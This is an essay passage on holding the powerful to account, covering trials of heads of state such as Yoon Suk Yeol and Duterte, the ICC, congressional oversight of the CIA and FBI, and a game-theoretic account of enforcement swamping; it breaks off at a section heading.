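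Chief Justice John Roberts argued that without immunity each president would be free to prosecute the last. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that a president who ordered navy commandos to assassinate a rival would now be immune. Roberts thought such examples far-fetched, but he did not explain why the rule wouldn't cover them.

That case never reached trial. Trump won the November 2024 election, and the special counsel dropped the federal charges because Justice Department policy bars prosecuting a sitting president. The New York conviction stood after the election because state prosecutors don't answer to the president, but the judge who sentenced him ten days before the inauguration imposed no punishment.

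Federal prosecutors in the United States belong to the executive branch, while prosecutors in Italy belong to the judiciary and those in Brazil and Chile are independent. Da Ros and Gehrke point out that heads of government often choose the attorney general or influence the choice, which helps them block investigations of themselves and push for investigations of their rivals. Some of the rise in convictions may therefore reflect new governments using the courts against old ones.

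Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced the former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison in September 2025 for plotting a coup, nearly three years after he lost an election. His supporters call this political revenge. But the charges concerned an attempt to stay in power illegally, and if courts refused such cases for fear of looking partisan, nobody else could try them.

Israel shows that a court can try a leader who is still in office if he doesn't control the prosecutors and judges. Benjamin Netanyahu went on trial for corruption in 2020, while he was prime minister, and the case has outlasted several governments without a verdict. On 25 November 2026 the judges proposed dropping the bribery charge, the most serious one. According to Israel National News' *Despite trial development* (2026), he still didn't plan to withdraw his pardon request to President Isaac Herzog.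 IsraelInfo reported that Herzog wouldn't consider it until Netanyahu's lawyers opened talks with the prosecutors. By the end of the month, i24NEWS's *Decisions ahead for Netanyahu and the prosecution* (2026) judged that the outcome mattered less politically than ever.

### Yoon and his bodyguards

South Korea's constitution also protects a sitting president from prosecution, except for insurrection or treason. That exception gave investigators a legal way to pursue Yoon Suk Yeol after he briefly imposed martial law in December 2024, but they still had to get into his house to arrest him.

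On 3 January 2025 investigators arrived with a warrant to detain South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and his guards held them off for more than five hours until they gave up. Before trying again, the investigators warned the guards that anyone who obstructed them could face prosecution. They came back on 15 January with a much larger force of police, most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators detained Yoon. Although neither side had become stronger in those twelve days, the guards had learned that the investigators would keep coming back and that the president might not be able to protect them afterwards.

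Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) notes that Yoon became the first sitting South Korean president to face arrest and indictment. But he was president mainly in name, because the National Assembly had impeached him on 14 December 2024, which suspended his powers and passed them to an acting president. By January he commanded little more than his bodyguards, who also had to worry about the acting government. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

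His cases had reached this point in early December 2026:

| Charge | Sentence | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison | Under appeal |
| Sending drones to North Korea to create a pretext for martial law | 23 years | The appeal court cut it from 30 years on 4 December |
| Resisting arrest, bypassing cabinet members and falsifying the martial law proclamation | 7 years | Final since 9 July |
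| False statements in the 2022 election campaign | 18 months, suspended | Upheld on appeal in November |

Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty in the insurrection case against Yoon (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). In the drone case, the judges found that Yoon thought he could use his authority as commander-in-chief for political gain (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). His lawyers intended to take his campaign conviction to the Supreme Court (Jung, *Yoon loses appeal in election law case*, 2026).

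The seven-year sentence matters most to the question of force because part of it punishes Yoon for using guards against the police. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) lists this among the offences the court confirmed. When a state can punish resistance afterwards, resisting is less attractive, especially to the guards.

Yoon declared martial law despite the threat of prison, which he probably understood better than most people. South Korean courts had convicted four former presidents since the mid-1990s, and he had been a leading prosecutor in two of those cases. He may have thought that he would succeed, or that he could justify the decree. He may also have expected his successor to prosecute him anyway, in which case the earlier convictions gave him a reason to gamble on keeping power.

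### Three generals after office

Rulers can keep some protection from prosecution after leaving office. According to Lutz and Reiger, Latin American dictators who faced a return to democracy went to great lengths to grant themselves amnesties by decree, law and even referendum. How long these amnesties lasted depended heavily on how much power the dictators kept.

Jorge Videla led the military government that seized power in Argentina in 1976, and thousands of people disappeared under its rule. The armed forces lost much of their standing when Britain defeated them in the Falklands War in 1982. They granted themselves an amnesty the next year, but the newly elected Congress cancelled it almost at once. In 1985 nine former junta members went on trial, and the judges convicted five of them. Videla refused to appoint a lawyer, and Lutz and Reiger describe him reading a book while the prosecutor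 set out the evidence. He received a life sentence.

But the army still had its weapons. Some officers rebelled in 1987, and Congress then passed a law protecting soldiers who had followed orders. In 1990 President Carlos Menem pardoned Videla. By the time Argentine courts struck down both the law and the pardon, the army was far weaker. The courts convicted Videla again, and he died in prison in 2013.

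Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile in 1973, left on much better terms. He lost a referendum in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990, but his own constitution let him stay head of the army for eight more years. An amnesty from 1978 covered most of the worst killings. In 1993, when investigators were looking into army payments to his son, soldiers in combat gear gathered near the presidential palace, and the government dropped the matter.

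Pinochet gave up command of the army in March 1998 and became a senator for life, which gave him immunity in Chile. That October he travelled to London for medical treatment, and British police arrested him at the request of a Spanish judge. Britain's highest court held that a former head of state had no immunity from a charge of torture, although it limited the case to acts after late 1988. The British government sent him home in March 2000 because of poor health.

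By then Chilean judges were less afraid of Pinochet. They had got around the amnesty by reasoning that if nobody had found the victim's body, the crime was an ongoing kidnapping and so fell outside the amnesty's dates. The courts removed his immunity and charged him several times, but he died in 2006 without a conviction.

Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades, resigned in 1998 during an economic collapse and mass protests. His vice-president took over, and many of his allies kept their positions. Prosecutors charged him in 2000 with embezzling hundreds of millions of dollars through charitable foundations, but the court decided he was too ill to stand trial. In 2001 gunmen killed a Supreme Court judge who had convicted Suharto's son Tommy of corruption, and another court later found that Tommy had ordered the murder. Suharto died in 2008. In 2025 President Prabowo Subianto, his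 former son-in-law, declared him a national hero.

Three cases are too few to separate the effect of lasting power from other differences between these countries, such as the quality of the evidence. They do suggest why the delay matters so much. A dictator who stays safe for even ten years after leaving office may by then be too old to stand trial.

### A court without police

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague was meant to close this gap. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, gives no immunity to heads of state. The court has issued warrants for several leaders in office, including Omar al-Bashir of Sudan in 2009, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya in 2011, Vladimir Putin of Russia in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel in 2024. None of the four has appeared before it.

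The International Criminal Court has no police force, so it relies on member states to make arrests. Bashir visited South Africa, a member, in 2015, and the government let him leave even though a South African court had ordered it to keep him there. Mongolia, another member, welcomed Putin in 2024, and Hungary welcomed Netanyahu the next year. When the Sudanese army overthrew Bashir in 2019, it jailed him in Sudan instead of sending him to The Hague.

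Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, has to answer to the International Criminal Court. He withdrew his country from the court in 2019, after it began looking into killings in his campaign against drugs, but it kept jurisdiction over earlier crimes. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had run in alliance with Duterte's daughter and said he wouldn't cooperate. Then the two families fell out, and in March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte at Manila airport and put him on a plane to the Netherlands.

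Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte led 'slaughter of civilians', prosecutors say* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity. According to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026), the charges list 84 murders as a sample of a much higher toll, which the national police put at more than 6,000 and human rights groups at up to 30,000. His lawyers argued that he was too frail to take part, but an independent panel found him fit.

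Duterte faced a court only after he left office and then lost the protection of his successor. The evidence against him was no weaker while he was president, and he had openly threatened to kill drug dealers.

The United States has never joined the International Criminal Court, and it can make the court's work difficult. Member states may refer crimes committed on their territory to the court, whatever the suspect's nationality, so American soldiers abroad could face charges. The US government objects that no state has to answer to an international tribunal it hasn't accepted. In *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller replies that any state may already try foreigners for atrocities, so a group of states should be able to give that power to a shared court. His argument seems legally right to me, but lawyers won't settle the dispute.

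In August 2026 the US government sanctioned the president of the International Criminal Court, Tomoko Akane, and one of the court's senior trial lawyers (AFP, 2026, *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence*). In September Trump called on every member state to leave, and Anderson (2026) noted in *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* that some had recently done so. On 9 October the United States extended the sanctions to the whole court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC."

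Such sanctions reach beyond the United States because foreign banks and software companies that do business there are afraid to serve anyone on the list. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts. The ICC said Washington had already targeted thirteen of its judges and prosecutors individually, and appealed to its 125 member states to make sure it could continue its work.

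Belgium had a similar experience in 2003. A 1993 law let its courts try atrocities committed anywhere, and victims filed complaints against leaders including Ariel Sharon, Fidel Castro and Paul Kagame. Lutz and Reiger note that most of these cases never got beyond a preliminary investigation. When complaints named senior Americans, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, suggested that NATO might have to move its headquarters out of Brussels. Belgium narrowed the law within months.

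In Nikiforakis's laboratory games, cooperation fell when players could punish their punishers. The ICC is in a worse position than those players because it cannot retaliate. US sanctions on ICC officials haven't stopped Duterte's trial, but he has no powerful state behind him. The sanctions are more likely to affect cases that prosecutors have not yet opened against people who have that backing.

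A stronger state can also bring a ruler to court by force. US troops seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid in January 2026 and took him to New York, where he pleaded not guilty to drug trafficking and firearms charges. Xinhua's *Maduro urges U.S. judge to dismiss charges* (2026) reports that he claims immunity as a head of state, and that his trial will begin on 1 June 2027 if the claim fails. American courts rejected a similar claim from Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, whom US forces captured after invading in 1989. When an Iraqi tribunal with American funding sentenced Saddam Hussein to death in 2006, he called the judges "servants of occupiers". He was guilty of terrible crimes, but the tribunal could try him only because a foreign army had defeated his own.

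### Does the threat of trial keep rulers in power?

A higher chance of punishment gives most criminals a reason to behave, but it can give a ruler who has already committed crimes a reason to commit more in order to stay in power, which is the best way to avoid a trial.

Suppose that a ruler has a 50% chance of losing the next election if it is fair, and a 20% chance of losing power if he rigs it. If he loses power, the chance of a conviction is 60%. The penalty for his past crimes is 100, and rigging the election adds 50. Leaving aside the other attractions of office, his expected punishment is:

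| | Fair election | Rigged election |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler with no past crimes | 0 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 = 6 |
| Ruler with past crimes | 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 150 = 18 |

The threat discourages the innocent ruler from rigging the election but encourages the guilty one to rig it. Doubling all the penalties strengthens the guilty ruler's incentive, since he then saves 24 instead of 12 by cheating. An amnesty for his past crimes would put him in the same position as the innocent ruler, but other rulers would notice and have less reason to avoid such crimes.

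The result changes if cheating doesn't help the ruler much. If a guilty ruler who rigs the election still has a 40% chance of losing power, his expected punishment is 36 for cheating and 30 for holding a fair vote, so he does better with a fair vote. The threat of trial therefore works best in countries where soldiers, officials and voters would probably remove a ruler who cheated, and those countries need it least.

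Daniel Krcmaric found that abusive rulers used to be about as likely as others to go into exile, but became roughly six times less likely after 1998, the year of the Rome Statute and Pinochet's arrest. In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), he gives evidence that such rulers now fight longer civil wars because they have nowhere safe to go, but also that the fear of prosecution deters some leaders from committing atrocities.

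Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in 2015 that when neighbouring countries prosecute human rights abusers, dictatorships built around one man become less likely to turn democratic. Other dictatorships were not affected in this way, probably because a ruling party or an army can expect to keep some influence after a transition to democracy and protect its members. A personal ruler has no such organisation to protect him.

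Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink found in 2010 that among countries that had moved towards democracy, those that held human rights trials went on to have less torture and killing by the state. The trials may not be the only cause, because a country that can put its former torturers on trial has usually already taken power away from them.

The most recent evidence is also mixed. *The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future*, a 2026 article by López and Dancy, combines a case study of Guatemala with a global data set of human rights prosecutions in domestic courts. Prosecutions were associated with more civic activism and mobilisation for democracy, but also with more polarisation and backlash against the political system. They seemed to have little effect on democratic institutions. Most of the officials in such data were not heads of government, so both the benefits and the harms of trying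 a ruler could be larger.

These findings are compatible. The prospect of a trial can restrain leaders before they commit serious crimes and make them much harder to remove afterward. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many leaders are still deciding whether to commit such crimes, which nobody knows.

Negotiators often try to escape the dilemma by offering a particular ruler safety if he leaves, while keeping the threat of prosecution for others. Persuading him to trust the offer is difficult. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003 as rebels attacked his capital, and the war ended soon afterwards. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and in 2012 a UN-backed court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Rulers who know what happened to him have reason to doubt similar offers.

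A ruler who gives up his army in return for an amnesty also gives up his means of enforcing it. As the weaker party, he has to rely on the good faith of people he may once have jailed. Pinochet seems to have understood this. He kept command of the army for eight years after he left the presidency, and no Chilean prosecutor charged him in that time.

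## Can a legislature oversee an agency that controls the secrets?

The hard part of holding spies to account is usually finding out what they did, whereas everybody knew roughly what Pinochet and Bashir had done and the difficulty was arresting them. The CIA could not hold out against the US Congress, which can cut its budget, rewrite the laws it works under and summon its director. But most of what Congress knows about the agency comes from the agency. The American record suggests that legislators can find out years later what a secret agency did, usually after a leak, but seldom in time to stop it.

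### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways legislators can watch government agencies to police patrols and fire alarms. On patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work, hoping to catch violations and discourage others. With fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to look into an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and acts when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mainly on alarms, and thought this was sensible because the people an agency harms do most of the watching at their own expense.

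Suppose that patrols examine 5% of an agency's decisions, and that a bad decision harms 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of noticing and getting Congress to listen. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the decision is secret and those 50 people never learn who harmed them, only the 5% chance of detection by patrols remains. Even if detection always led to punishment, the punishment would have to be more than 20 times the gain to deter anyone.

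A legislature can seldom rely on complaints from the public to oversee an intelligence agency, because people whose phones the agency taps rarely find out. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called intelligence a "black box" in an interview for *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon 2008). Reporters, academics and interest groups watch almost everything else the government does. Graham pointed out that journalists at *The Washington Post* raised the alarm when the Walter Reed military hospital was treating wounded soldiers badly.

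Oversight then depends on insiders, who risk their careers and sometimes prison by disclosing secrets. In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring international calls and emails without warrants. Grossman and Simon note that Congress's own secrecy rules kept it from stirring up public anger about this, so it depended on people in the agency talking to reporters.

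### Hoover's files and the Church Committee

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until he died in 1972, and he kept files in his own office on the private lives of politicians. In 1962 he told President Kennedy's staff that the FBI knew about the president's contacts with a woman who was also seeing a Mafia boss. Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement two years later. Richard Nixon wanted him gone in 1971 but told aides he feared Hoover would bring others down with him, including Nixon himself.

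Hoover rarely needed to threaten anyone, since no politician could be sure what his own file contained. His popularity with the public also protected him, and historians can't say how much of his long tenure he owed to the files. But the files show that an information gap can give an agency a way to punish its overseers as well as hide its conduct.

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a programme called COINTELPRO, which tried to ruin people and groups that Hoover considered dangerous. In *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, Johnson (2003) lists targets ranging from the Ku Klux Klan to civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. In 1964 agents sent Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. COINTELPRO came to light because burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and posted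 its files to newspapers. Hoover ended the programme the next month.

Congress had not wanted to know what the CIA was doing. When the agency's director tried to tell Senator John Stennis, one of his main overseers, about operations abroad in 1973, Stennis stopped him and said, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" That attitude changed after the Watergate scandal and a series of newspaper reports in late 1974 that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate. It uncovered plots to assassinate foreign leaders, illegal opening of mail, files on more than a million Americans, and the details of COINTELPRO. Hoover had died nearly three years before the committee was set up, and his secretary had destroyed his personal files, which she said held only private letters.

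### Who in Congress gets to know

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House of Representatives did the same in 1977. A 1980 law requires intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant planned ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, the agencies must also report illegal activities and serious failures.

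The president has to tell the congressional intelligence committees about covert action, meaning secret attempts to influence events abroad. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the briefing to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. These members have often had to listen without taking notes or consulting their staff. After one such briefing on the NSA's warrantless monitoring in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he couldn't show the letter to a typist. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate what he had heard. He could do little more than send the letter and keep a sealed copy.

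These rules also assume that officials tell the truth. In the 1980s President Reagan's national security staff secretly funded rebels in Nicaragua, against the wishes of Congress and partly with money from arms sales to Iran. Johnson writes that the staff denied it to the committees' leaders face to face, and that a newspaper in the Middle East revealed the operation in 1986.

Even honest officials may volunteer little. Senator Mike DeWine said that they answer questions, "but you have to ask the right questions". Mary Sturtevant, a Senate Intelligence Committee staff member, explained why this is hard in a 1992 article (recalled in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, 2013). She wrote that the committee was especially reliant on information from the agencies it hoped to oversee, and that few outsiders had both the access and the desire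 to give it other information.

A member who does know the truth may be unable to use it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong, but he couldn't say so. Three months later, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists documents proving that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme in 2015.

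### The CIA's interrogation programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. In August 2002 its interrogators began using methods such as waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The agency briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees the next month. It did not tell the other members until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

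In 2009 the CIA gave Graham four dates on which it said it had briefed him. He was known for writing down everything he did. His notebooks showed that three of the briefings had never taken place, and the agency conceded that he was right.

The CIA had videotaped the interrogation of two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, heard in early 2003 that the agency planned to destroy the tapes and advised against it in writing. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of the agency's clandestine service, had all 92 tapes destroyed. According to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* (2014), he did this over the objections of the White House counsel and the director of national intelligence.

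The public learned about the tapes in December 2007, and the Senate committee began to investigate. Its staff read thousands of cables describing the taped interrogations and found that the treatment was much harsher than the CIA had described to the committee. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to examine the whole programme.

In her foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, describes the conditions under which its staff worked. The CIA insisted that they work in a building the agency leased, not at the Senate. A small group spent almost four years there reading more than six million pages of cables, emails and other records. They didn't interview any CIA officials, because the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation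 and the agency wouldn't compel its employees to appear. Instead, they used transcripts of interviews by the CIA's inspector general. The committee approved the study, which was more than 6,700 pages long, in December 2012.

The staff worked on computers that the CIA supplied. In 2010 about 900 documents disappeared from these computers, and the agency eventually admitted removing them. The staff had also found drafts of an internal CIA review that agreed with many of their criticisms. The drafts became important in June 2013, when the CIA disputed some of those same criticisms in its official response.

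In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's part of the network to find out how committee staff had got the review. A CIA lawyer then asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. Feinstein, normally a strong supporter of the agency, denounced the search in the Senate that March. John Brennan, the CIA's director, rejected the accusation. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised.

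The committee published a summary of about 500 pages on 9 December 2014, after arguing with the administration for months over what to black out. It concluded that the interrogations had been more brutal than the CIA had admitted, that they were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the agency had repeatedly given Congress, the White House and the Justice Department inaccurate information about them.

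The CIA agreed that it had run the programme badly at first and had failed to hold people accountable. It denied systematically misleading anyone, and maintained that interrogations of these prisoners had produced intelligence that helped stop attacks. Brennan added that nobody could know whether the prisoners had talked because of the harsh methods. Six Republican members of the committee published a dissent. One of their complaints, which the CIA shared, was that the study's staff hadn't interviewed the people they were accusing.

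The lack of interviews is a fair objection to some of the study's claims about motive, because a cable doesn't show whether the officer who wrote it was lying or mistaken. The objection is much weaker against the finding that the agency's statements were wrong, since the staff checked them against the agency's own records. The CIA was also partly responsible for the lack of interviews.

Officials who ran the programme had nothing like a head of state's immunity, but the Justice Department had approved the methods in 2002, and in 2009 it promised not to prosecute anyone who had kept to its advice. The consequences were slight:

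| Who | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| Jose Rodriguez, who ordered the destruction of the tapes | No charges. The CIA reprimanded him by letter in 2011, after he had retired |
| Officers involved with two prisoners who died | The Justice Department closed both cases in 2012 without charges |
| James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, psychologists who designed the methods | The CIA paid their company $81 million. They settled a lawsuit by two former prisoners and a dead prisoner's family in 2017 |
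| The five employees who got into the committee's files | A review board chosen by Brennan recommended no discipline |
| John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken publicly about waterboarding | 30 months in prison for giving a reporter a covert officer's name |

This failed the deterrence condition. The committee detected the wrongdoing, but the chance of a sanction was close to zero, and the person who went to prison was one of those who had talked. The study did help to change the rules. President Obama had restricted interrogation methods by executive order in 2009, and Feinstein warned in her foreword that a later president could cancel the order "with the stroke of a pen". Congress wrote the limits into law in 2015.

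### Is Congress weak because of secrecy or because of itself?

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that executive secrecy is only part of the problem. She interviewed more than eighty legislators, staff and intelligence officials, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, she traces much of the weakness to two things Congress controls, its own expertise and its power over money.

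Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency, whereas a third or more of the members of the armed services committees have usually served in the military. New members of the intelligence committees therefore have to learn the subject from scratch. Graham told Zegart that learning the basics usually took half of a senator's eight-year term on the committee. The Senate had dropped its limit on committee terms a few years before she wrote, but the House still had one.

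Members also gain little from overseeing intelligence well. Intelligence work brings no jobs to most districts, and members can't tell voters what they have done. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, public and secret, against 104 for the Foreign Affairs Committee. Zegart acknowledges that such counts miss a lot, including phone calls between staff and the deterrent effect of a possible hearing.

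The intelligence committees authorise spending, but separate appropriations committees provide the money. Grossman and Simon found that intelligence officials much prefer dealing with the appropriators, who see less of the secret information. So the members who know most about a bad programme can't easily cut off its funding. After the 2001 attacks, an independent commission recommended giving both powers to the same members, but Congress largely declined because the appropriators didn't want to lose their power over funding.

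Other critics blame the executive. The Cato Institute argues that Congress has both a right and a duty to examine secrets, and that the intelligence committees are small and "too easily co-opted". E-International Relations similarly argues that committees tend to end up protecting the agencies they oversee. Supporters of term limits have also used this argument. Zegart replies that Congress has never limited terms on the armed services committees, which should face the same danger.

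The interrogation case suggests both explanations are right. The study's staff had expertise, since its lead investigator, Daniel Jones, worked on it for more than six years, but the CIA still destroyed evidence, removed documents and searched their files. The agency risked little by doing this, partly because the committee couldn't quickly cut its budget. Some of what Zegart blames on Congress also comes from secrecy, since voters can't reward work they never hear about. Ending term limits and giving the committees control of money wouldn't make the agencies honest, but it would increase the risk they take when they deceive Congress.

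Some people also think Congress oversees too much. William Casey, who ran the CIA under Reagan, told an interviewer that Congress's job was to stay out of his way. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019), people in the agencies suspect that members of Congress leak and want information for political purposes. The Congressional Research Service records the complaint that the number of detailed inquiries burdens the agencies. Some former officials have blamed the Church Committee for making the CIA timid before 2001.

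That last claim is hard to test because nobody knows which operations a bolder agency would have tried. Although the commission that investigated the 2001 attacks had strong reason to look for such harm and called congressional oversight "dysfunctional", it recommended more oversight.

### Watchdogs inside the government

An inspector general investigates waste and wrongdoing inside a department and has access to its files, which makes up for much of what Congress can't see. In 1989 Congress gave the CIA an inspector general who needs Senate confirmation, because it thought the agency had done too little to police itself before the Iran affair. The holder of that post confirmed the search of the Senate's files in 2014, and Congress would probably not have got Brennan's apology without him.

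The president can dismiss inspectors general, but the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 without the notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. Eight sued. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reports that the judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate them, partly because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again.

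*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general and his administration had held up funding for the council that coordinates their work. The Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026) opposes a bill that would abolish the council. Lawmakers of both parties had already warned in the autumn of 2025 that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025).

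The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has had similar trouble. Congress set it up to check that counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it with one member and no quorum.

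Two of those members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" if the president could dismiss members at will. An appeals court suspended his ruling in July. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that presidents may fire the members of independent agencies, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports. The board's case was still before the appeals court in November.

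Trump's supporters argue that voters elect the president to run the executive branch, and that officials he can't dismiss answer to nobody. This is a serious argument about most agencies, but it is weaker for a body whose purpose is to tell Congress when the executive breaks the law, because officials who can be dismissed for finding violations have a strong reason not to look for them.

The November 2026 elections may matter more than the court cases. Grossman and Simon point out that officials can often ignore members of the minority party, who can't issue subpoenas by themselves. Democrats won both chambers and will control the committees from January 2027. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urges them to demand answers about the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies. They will have the power and a political reason to ask, but looking only for embarrassing answers would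 give the agencies an excuse not to respond.

### The British committee

Britain's equivalent depends on the government even more. The prime minister nominates the members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, ministers can withhold information from it, and the prime minister can make it cut material from its reports. In 2018 the committee abandoned its inquiry into British involvement in the mistreatment of prisoners because the government wouldn't let it question most of the officers it wanted to hear from. The next year Boris Johnson held back its report on Russian interference until after a general election.

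The committee's chairman, Lord Beamish, complained in 2025 that its staff worked for the Cabinet Office, which the committee oversees, and that its budget had hardly grown since 2013, while the agencies' budgets had grown a great deal. The government does use the committee as a check on its own secrecy. When the House of Commons demanded papers about Lord Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, the government agreed to refer redactions on national security grounds to the committee. In November 2026 Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, wrote to Lord Beamish that her officials would first review a further batch and then refer the documents they thought needed redacting.

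British courts have also had to rely on what an agency told them. MI5, the domestic security service, gave several courts false evidence about a neo-Nazi informer, saying it had never confirmed to a journalist that the man worked for it. The BBC disproved this with its reporter's notes and a recording of his conversations with an MI5 officer. The courts might never have learned the truth if MI5 had held the only record. In July 2026, after an official watchdog criticised MI5 over the case, the government said it would tighten oversight, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

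## What happens when violators outnumber the capacity to punish them?

Congress had trouble punishing the CIA because it couldn't see what the agency was doing. An enforcer can also fail when it sees every violation, because there are too many to punish.

When violations outgrow a fixed capacity to punish them, each violator's risk of punishment falls, which tempts more people to break the rule and lowers the risk further. Kleiman (2005) called this enforcement swamping in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control for the US Justice Department.

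### Why the same people can end up honest or dishonest

Suppose that each of 100 people can gain 10 by breaking a rule, that the sanction is 40, and that inspectors can impose 10 sanctions a round. The inspectors see every violation, but if there are more than ten, they choose whom to punish at random. By the deterrence condition, breaking the rule is no longer worthwhile once the risk of punishment exceeds one in four.

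| People breaking the rule | Risk for each | Expected sanction | Average profit from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 100% | 40 | −30 |
| 20 | 50% | 20 | −10 |
| 30 | 33% | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| 40 | 25% | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 17% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 4 | 6 |

In this example, with 100 people, the tipping point is 40 violators. If 30 people are breaking the rule, they lose by it on average, so some of them stop. That raises the risk for the others, who stop too, until everyone obeys. If 60 people are breaking it, the other 40 would gain by joining them, and before long all 100 are doing it. Both outcomes are stable, because the inspectors are certain to punish a lone violator when everyone else obeys, and anyone who starts obeying when everyone else cheats gives up an average profit of 6.

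The long-run level of cheating therefore depends on how many people cheat at first. If a false rumour that the inspectors are on strike persuades 50 people to cheat for one round, the cheating can continue after everybody learns that the rumour was false.

Each additional sanction per round raises the tipping point by four people, so a capacity of 20 puts it at 80. If all 100 people are already cheating, they keep cheating, and the inspectors punish 20 people a round instead of 10. With a capacity above 25, cheating leaves people worse off than complying even when everyone cheats, so they stop and the inspectors have almost nobody left to punish.

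A government could then dismiss the extra inspectors to save money, because once everyone is complying, ten sanctions a round are enough to keep them honest. A temporary crackdown can therefore have a lasting effect. Kleiman noted that violators could still overwhelm the smaller force again if enough of them agreed to offend on the same day.

He thought offenders rarely coordinate because they seldom meet, but they usually don't need to. Members of a foraging band have to talk before they can safely act against a bully, whereas once there are too many cheats to punish, the cheats protect each other even if they have never met.

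### Punishing a few people first

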